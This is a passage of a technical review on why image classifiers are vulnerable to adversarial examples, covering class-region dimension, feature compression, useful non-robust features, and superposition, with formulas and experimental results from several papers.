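The search for a confident image starts from random noise, and with a standard network it ends very close to where it began. The samples therefore still look like noise, and their participation ratio is largely that of the noise. This can be checked with a result from Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. If P samples come from a distribution with a true ratio γ, and every coordinate is observed, the measured ratio is approximately

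$$\frac{1}{1/P + 1/\gamma}.$$

For a million images of uniform noise, this gives about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size. The reported figures for standard networks are about 3,060 and just over 130,000, so the starting images would have scored about the same without a network.

The measurement is still informative about the network, because only a fragile network becomes 90% confident after such a small change to random noise. But when the change is this small, the dimension and the distance are not independent evidence. Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 600 to nearly zero as the participation ratio rises, and present this as a successful prediction of their theory. Some such relation is bound to appear, because samples that barely move must keep nearly the same ratio as the noise they started from.

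They repeated the search for trucks starting from natural images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and networks with longer distances from noise also had longer distances from natural images. This supports using noise to measure distance, but it doesn't show what dimension the samples would have had if the search had started elsewhere.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on dimension in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*. They took random flat slices through training images of other classes and searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence. Two flat surfaces in a 3,072-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072. So if slices with k dimensions are enough to meet the class region, the region's effective dimension is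 about 3,072 − k. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class, and the choice of starting images made no difference. The high dimension of a standard network's class regions is therefore unlikely to be just a product of starting from noise.

### Does a lower dimension make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. The networks' robust accuracies ranged from 0% to just over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have class regions of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

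The participation ratio also differed a lot between classes within one network. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, it was 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and samples from every class looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these regions were recognisable as those animals.

These results don't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training could cause both the robustness and the lower dimension, because it keeps the regions of wrong classes away from the training images. If those regions also move away from random noise, the search has to change the noise more, which can lower the participation ratio.

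The confidence threshold is another possible cause of the correlation. Robust networks usually give a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image a confidence of only 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often give at least 95%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes a typical correctly classified image for a robust network but not for a standard one. That alone would make a robust network's region smaller and harder to reach. To test for causation, researchers would have to lower the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and then attack the network.

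Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation in their earlier slicing experiments. Networks whose class regions had a higher dimension coped better with random noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption. More training data and wider networks raised the dimension. Random corruption differs from an adversarial attack, and the two studies measured dimension differently, so both correlations may be real. If they are, a low dimension is not a general sign of robustness.

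### Feature compression: relying on too few directions

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that networks are vulnerable because they use too few of the directions in their input, which sounds like the opposite problem. The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which noted that MNIST classifiers typically reduce 784 pixel values to 10 outputs.

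Gao and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns d classes with one training point each, where every point has d coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It compares two classifiers. The first assigns each input to the nearest training point. With high probability, all pairs of points are at least about √(2d) apart, so an attacker has to move a training point by at least half that distance to change its class. The second is a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class at each training point. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation whose size does not grow with d is enough to change the network's prediction. For d = 3,072, the nearest-point classifier withstands any change shorter than about 39, while a change of about 3 typically causes the network to misclassify. As d grows, the network's robustness relative to the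 nearest-point classifier falls in proportion to 1/√d.

The network's score for one class has to be zero at the other d − 1 training points, so it can respond only to the one direction perpendicular to all of them. A training point has a length of about √d, or 55, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1. The attacker can remove this component, and raise the score of another class with a change of similar size, while leaving almost all of the input as it was.

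On the concentric spheres, the distance to the nearest error, relative to the length of the input, shrank at the same rate. No model with the same error rate could be much more robust there, whereas here a far more robust classifier exists for the same data.

The theorem depends heavily on having as many training points as dimensions. With only 1,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, each point would have a component of length about 46 outside the span of the others, and the network could use all of it. Another theorem allows 2ᵈ points in two classes, but the label then depends on a single hidden bit, which the linear network has to recover exactly. For nonlinear networks, the theorem describes only small changes around a point, and its scaling assumes that the network's gradients point in random directions.

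Gao and colleagues also give a less formal argument that covers trained networks. Suppose θ is the angle between the network's gradient and the straight line to the closest image of another class. A step along that line changes the network's output only cos θ times as much as an equal step along the gradient. If the gradient keeps roughly the same length, an attacker who follows it can get the same change in output over a much shorter distance.

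They tested this on four photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The attack needed a change of only 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs, and their formula predicted 3% to 8%. But half the pixel distance is a poor measure of how large a change an ideal classifier could withstand, since much of the difference may be in the background or the dog's pose.

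For MNIST, they dealt with a similar problem by erasing part of each 7 until the network classified it as a 1, and measuring the distance between the two versions. The attack on the original 7s needed perturbations of between 25% and 82% of half that distance, and more than 50% for four of the five images. By this measure, the networks were less fragile than the theorem might suggest, although the attack was FGSM, which may have missed smaller perturbations. With so few images and such strong assumptions in the theorems, the results do not establish that compression is the root cause. Gao and colleagues list more general data, architectures and training methods as future work.

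### Why using few directions leaves a large region

The two explanations are more compatible than they seem, because a network limits a class region only in the directions to which it responds. If it responded to 12 directions out of 3,072, an input could change freely in the other 3,060 without losing its label, so the region would have a very high dimension. An attacker could also move an input into the region by changing it along only those 12 directions. If the radii are large enough to make the second term zero, the ellipsoid formula gives a squared distance of 12/6 = 2, which is less than the maximum of 3 for the usual ℓ∞ budget. Real networks respond to different directions around different images, so this description applies only locally.

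In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect by changing how networks train. They call a layer compressible if a few neurons or a few singular values account for nearly all of its weights. Singular values are the factors by which the layer's weight matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions. Engineers often want compressible layers because they can remove the other neurons or singular values with little loss of accuracy.

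If the overall size of a layer's weights is fixed, concentrating it in fewer singular values makes the largest one larger. The usual measure of size, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A layer with a norm of 20 could have 400 singular values of 1 or four of 10. In the second case, a perturbation along one of the four dominant directions grows tenfold. This raises the upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant L, and a larger L lowers the guaranteed input margin, m/L. Barsbey and colleagues prove bounds on L that rise with compressibility. In a network with two hidden layers, the resulting bound on robustness correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack.

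One experiment on MNIST held the Frobenius norm fixed and added a penalty that favoured a few dominant singular values. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the adversarial perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant directions. More compressible convolutional networks and transformers were also easier to attack on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made networks more robust overall but did not remove this effect. Compressibility, but not larger weights alone, also made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single perturbation works on many images.

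Barsbey and colleagues note that compression can also shrink a network's weights or remove its sensitivity to directions that lead off the data manifold, and either effect should improve robustness. They cite earlier work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and only extreme sparsity harmed it.

These results give some reason to doubt that compact features protect a network. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020) argues that ignoring redundant features helps a network generalise but leaves it open to attacks on the few features it still uses. A loss function that pulls each class into a tight cluster rewards a network for discarding differences between images of the same class. Even if the features of a class collapse to a single point, the inputs that map to that point can form a huge region. However,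 neither Gao and colleagues nor Barsbey and colleagues measured how tightly the features of each class cluster. A network could form tight clusters and still use many input directions, with weights spread evenly across them.

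## Training on mislabelled adversarial images: useful but fragile features

A network that responds to only a few input directions is easier to attack, but that doesn't explain why training picks directions that are so easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class of new images, and that a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training uses these patterns because they raise accuracy.

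### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature in their sense is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this remains true under the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

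$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0. It predicts the class of unaltered images, but an attacker can alter the images so that it indicates the wrong class on average.

Two equally useful linear features can differ in robustness. If f(x) is w·x plus a constant, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower y·f(x) by ε times the length of w. Because f has variance 1, that length is 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the data along w. The feature is therefore robust only if ρs exceeds ε. With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, it is robust if s is 1 but not if s is 0.1.

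Ordinary training rewards both features equally, whereas adversarial training favours the robust one. In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the last hidden layer as the network's features, and do not address how a network packs many features into them.

### Removing the fragile features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They trained a robust network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its last-layer activations in the robust network close to those of x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. The starting image has no link to that label, so in principle only the features that the robust network uses still predict it.

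As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original test images:

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
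| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, so the architecture and the ordinary training procedure can't be the whole cause of vulnerability.

The gain disappears under larger perturbations, however. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At 3/255, the network trained on robust images was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the new network was again using fragile features, which it had learned from the supposedly robust images. This fits the hypothesis of *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021)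 that fragile features respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger, recognisable ones.

### Images that look mislabelled

The second experiment keeps the fragile features and makes the visible ones useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training image. They altered each image with 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign it to its target class, then labelled it as that class. They then trained a new network only on these altered images and tested it on the original test set with the correct labels.

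The target class was random in one variant. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so altered cats were labelled "deer" and altered birds were labelled "cat". The changes to each image had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
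|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result is surprising because a person could learn nothing from the random labels and would learn the wrong names from the next-class labels, calling every cat a deer and scoring close to 0% on the test set. The network trained on next-class labels scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When the researchers shifted the test labels to the next class, as a person would have learned them, it scored only 16.2%. It had relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible objects, although both predicted the training labels. When the researchers used a robust network to make the altered images, the new network scored 5.8% on the original test labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it mostly learned what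 a person would.

The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Dogs make up 118 of the dataset's 203 original ImageNet categories, so unless the researchers balanced the test set, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), part of a discussion of the paper in the online journal *Distill*, offers another possible explanation for the random-label result. A perturbation towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust cat features. When the labels are random, no visible feature contradicts this weak cue, so a network can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. The same method scored 6.81% on the next-class images, which is below chance, because the visible features there point firmly to the wrong class. The 43.7%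 next-class result is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% random-label result.

A linear classifier illustrates how a network can learn from perturbations. If its weights are w, the best ℓ2 attack adds a multiple of w to images with one target label and subtracts it from images with the other. The altered images then contain a copy of the weights, with a sign that matches the label. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a related result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. An earlier proof, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, required the training images to be mutually orthogonal.

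### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which each class follows a normal distribution. The class means are μ and −μ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big).$$

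The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, because even a small difference between the classes is informative there. In effect, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), while the limit on the attacker's perturbation is set in ordinary ℓ2 distance. Features along low-variance directions are non-robust because a perturbation that is tiny in ℓ2 distance can be large in Mahalanobis distance.

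Suppose that μ is (1, 0.1) and that the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. The mean is one standard deviation from the midpoint in the first direction and two in the second, so the second is the better predictor. The classifier gives the second direction 40 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time, but a point at the class mean is 0.125 from the boundary. Using only the first direction would increase that distance to 1 but reduce accuracy to 84%.

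To measure the mismatch, they consider an attacker who pays a penalty of strength C for larger perturbations. If the variances in the d directions are v₁ to v_d, the attack raises the ordinary classifier's loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \Big(1 + \frac{1}{C v_i - 1}\Big)^2 - d.$$

For a fixed total variance, this increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 10, for example, it is 0.47 for two variances of 1 and 3.12 for variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

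For small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker, they prove that adversarial training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ grows with the budget. The classifier behaves as if every direction had extra variance, which matters most in directions that had little. In the two-direction example, setting 1/λ to 0.1 makes the two weights nearly equal. The distance from the class mean to the boundary rises to 0.77, and accuracy falls to 86%.

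This resembles the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described. They attributed the tilt to overfitting, but here the tilted boundary is the most accurate one possible on new data. In this model, greater robustness lowers accuracy, as it does in an earlier theorem about many weakly correlated features. Ilyas and colleagues also give a similar example without this trade-off, in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier.

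### Why attacks transfer between networks

If the fragile features are in the data, networks trained separately on the same task should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those features in one network should then fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this transfer between networks to similar weights, and shared features would explain why the weights are similar.

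To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, though, and those most like a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, and best of all to other adversarially trained networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included an ordinary classifier but consistently positive between robust ones, and transfer followed the same pattern. Shared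 non-robust features alone can't explain these results, because they should make transfer strongest between ordinary networks, which rely on them most. *Defense That Attacks* suggests that adversarially trained networks share more meaningful features, and that attacks on those features transfer.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without using features that other networks share. He trained a target network f and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack looks for an image x′ within the budget that minimises

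$$\text{loss}(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{loss}(f_i, x', y),$$

so that f chooses the target class t while the other ten keep the true class y. He then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Success on the target network | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, next-class labels |
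|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned what a person would learn from them, and nothing useful from the perturbations. The PGD row also shows that the preference for fragile features depends on the attack, since the new network relied more on the visible content. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with a small ℓ2 budget.

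Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no fragile direction. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from about −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip nearly every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its output steeply between very similar images. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

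Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs such as overfitting would not get rid of adversarial examples. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their account of transfer predicts. The reply is sound, although the original paper's title suggests that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

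Another objection was that the new network simply copies the old one through its labels. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) tested this by briefly training a CIFAR-10 network, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and using it to label the training images. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images that it mislabelled, without altering them. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set, so a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations.

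Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had proposed that features are passed on in this way, and that Nakkiran's images rule out mere copying. A comparison of his two training sets supports them. In both sets, the labels nearly always match the original network's predictions, and only the perturbations differ. The new network learns something about the true classes from PGD perturbations but not from the others, so the labels alone can't explain the result.

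Neither side had measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are, so Crawford and colleagues ran each successful adversarial example through four retrained copies of the attacked network. If the copies' average output barely changed, they counted the example as a bug specific to the original network. By their loosest threshold, 64.3% of successful examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore most common at very small perturbations, while PGD at the usual budget almost always changes something the copies also respond to.

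After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, but 85.7% of non-transferring ones went back to the true label. The measure relies on the assumption that whatever the copies share comes from the data, but some of it could come from their common architecture and training method.

### Do other kinds of learning find these features useful?

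In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. The networks learned by matching altered versions of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, or removing noise (diffusion). The researchers trained them on "robust" or "non-robust" images, fitted a linear classifier to the features, and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on ordinary images.

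On CIFAR-10, the robust images preserved at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy under every learning method, while the non-robust images preserved as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the non-robust images preserved 65% with labels but only 7% with contrastive learning. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method.

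The transfer result limits the original account because it shows that which fragile features networks share depends on the training method as well as the data. The evidence on usefulness is weaker. The visible content of each non-robust image is unrelated to its label, and a method that never sees labels has little reason to learn a faint pattern instead of that content. Such a method can therefore miss a pattern that does predict the class.

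Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images and found the same kind of feature as in everyday photographs. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, although robust feature leakage could account for part of this.

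Mouton and colleagues also tested networks on images with blur, noise and other accidental damage. Accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89% for an ordinary PathMNIST network and from 76.08% to 45.78% for an adversarially trained one. They attribute the ordinary network's larger drop to non-robust features, which would make these features fragile even without an attack. But they did not train the ordinary networks to cope with such damage, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap.

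## More features than dimensions: the superposition account

A network has to store the patterns it learns, whether or not they are robust, and a layer with 512 activations may need to represent far more than 512 properties of an image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can do this by letting properties share dimensions, and that this sharing makes the networks easier to attack. Later papers use this to explain adversarial examples, but disagree about how much it explains.

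### How features share dimensions

In this work, a feature is a property of the input, such as "has fur", and the network represents it as a direction in a layer's feature space. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Later layers can read feature j back by taking the dot product of h with its direction:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

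The second term is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. It vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m dimensions has at most m perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than m features, so some directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder can still recover the features to a stated accuracy.

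Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120° apart. Each pair then has a dot product of cos 120°, or −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, the read-outs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU leaves the first two at half their correct values. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

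Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of W is one feature's direction. When every feature was usually active, the networks represented only as many features as they had hidden units. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, first in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions) and then in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition.

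### Why overlap helps an attacker

On ordinary inputs, most features are inactive and interference stays small. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, each in the direction that does the most harm. Suppose 100 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Pushing each by 0.05 in the harmful direction moves the target's read-out by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with overlaps between features in place of weights. The superposition account adds that training produces many small weights because they let the network store more features.

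How much the overlap helps depends on the norm. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 can move the target's read-out by 0.55 (including 0.05 from changing the target itself), compared with 0.05 if there were no overlap. The 100 pushes have an ℓ2 length of 0.5, however, and an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could move the read-out by 0.5 without any superposition, just by changing the target feature. With superposition, the best attack moves it by

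$$0.5 \times \sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.71.$$

So the same overlaps make an ℓ∞ attacker 11 times as effective, but an ℓ2 attacker only 1.4 times.

The quantity under the square root is 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps. When features of length 1 are spread evenly, it equals the number of features per dimension. In the triangle, for example, three features share two dimensions, and the quantity is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. If the ReLU does not interfere, the squared error an ℓ2 attack can cause should therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this relationship when they set the ℓ2 budget to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

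They were "hesitant to speculate" about how much this explains adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations exist that do not involve superposition. They also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input.

### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives four lines of evidence that superposition is a major, perhaps the primary, cause of adversarial examples. The first is theoretical. Superposition could explain why attacks look like noise (they push many unrelated features), why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (the network gives up storage capacity) and why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images (the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features). This is weak evidence by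 itself, since other accounts explain many of the same facts.

The second and third lines are experiments on toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Gorton and Lewis measure superposition as features per dimension. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared entries of W roughly counts the stored features, and dividing by the number of hidden units gives the measure. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features, apparently by mistake, since the result could then hardly exceed 1.)

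To vary the amount of superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition and more vulnerability, apart from a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the attack, but they argue that this should make the sparse models look more robust.

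To change robustness, Gorton and Lewis trained new models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. These models had less superposition than ordinary models at the same sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But the robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. Adversarial training may also protect a model in ways unrelated to superposition.

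### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same toy model to look for the reason. At four sparsity levels, adversarially trained models stored fewer features than ordinarily trained ones. To see which features they dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest.

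The settings made this outcome likely. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 depending on sparsity. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the budget was several times what the attacker needed to erase or fake any one of them. The experiment shows that training drops features an attacker can overwhelm, but real features may not divide so clearly into weak and strong ones.

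Elimadi also added up each feature's overlaps with all the others. The average total was between 0 and 2 for dropped features and close to −1 for kept ones. An antipodal pair produces a total of −1, which does little harm because the ReLU removes negative interference. These totals don't support Elimadi's conclusion that the model drops weak features partly because their interference is harmful. Elimadi measured them after training, when a dropped feature's direction has a length below 0.01 and causes almost no interference. The totals reach 2 only because Elimadi first rescaled the directions.

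If this account is right, it weakens part of the case that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. A model that drops its fragile features becomes more robust because an attacker can no longer use them, and it has less superposition because it stores fewer features. Adversarial training would then increase robustness and reduce superposition without either change causing the other. The experiments that vary sparsity avoid this problem.

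### Predicting the attack from the arrangement of features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether the arrangement of features predicts the attack itself. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network is linear and passes its input through m hidden units, with m smaller than k. Because the correct class can always be computed, the researchers could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer.

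For an attack from class s to class t, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes each input in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s),$$

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions from which it reads the two classes. In this task, the network stores and reads each class along nearly the same direction. Suppose that class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 alone. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the attack changes class 3's evidence by −√2 for every change of 1 in the evidence for class 2. The largest change is then to a class that seems to have nothing to do with the attack.

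PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). But the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, so it gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition. The match therefore shows that PGD finds the gradient, but not that superposition makes the network vulnerable.

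Robust accuracy provides better evidence for that. At a budget of 0.2, a network with eight classes and two hidden units had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while one with ten classes and five hidden units had 87.2%. When a network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

The arrangement also affected transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data:

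| Which inputs tend to be active together | Similarity of arrangement between networks (six classes, two hidden units) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Those of paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Those of neighbouring classes in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Networks tend to arrange features so that those often active together interfere little. Strong correlations in the data therefore leave fewer possible arrangements, and separately trained networks learn nearly the same one. Their arrangements may differ by a rotation, but rotating all the directions together doesn't change their dot products, so the best attack stays the same. All these networks had to learn the same kind of evidence, but attacks rarely transferred between networks with different arrangements. Shared features may therefore not be enough for transfer, which would refine Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

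### Larger networks

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small patches, with a bottleneck of m units just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the score of every class. They compared this with the overlap between each class's direction and the direction from the original class to the wrong one, leaving out those two classes. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered that for "horse". The results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were:

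| Bottleneck width | Correlation between overlap and effect on other classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation confirms that overlaps in the last layer shape an attack's side effects. This is expected at a width of 2, where all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. The robust accuracy is more informative, and it barely changed. The attack succeeded on about 80% of correctly classified images at a width of 2 and about 85% at a width of 10, although the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

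Robust accuracy stayed flat while accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with clean accuracy, which Stevinson and colleagues cite as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The same results fit poorly with the superposition account, since removing most of the overlap in the last layer gave no protection. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, could still be responsible.

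Gorton and Lewis's fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of this network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each set of activations from a few of them. For a given number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network responds to fewer details of the image, so its activations vary less and are easier to rebuild, whether or not its features overlap.

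Images attacked with PGD also activated more dictionary features than clean images in the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 351 compared with 126. This is consistent with an attack that pushes many features at once. However, images attacked with FGSM activated only 128.

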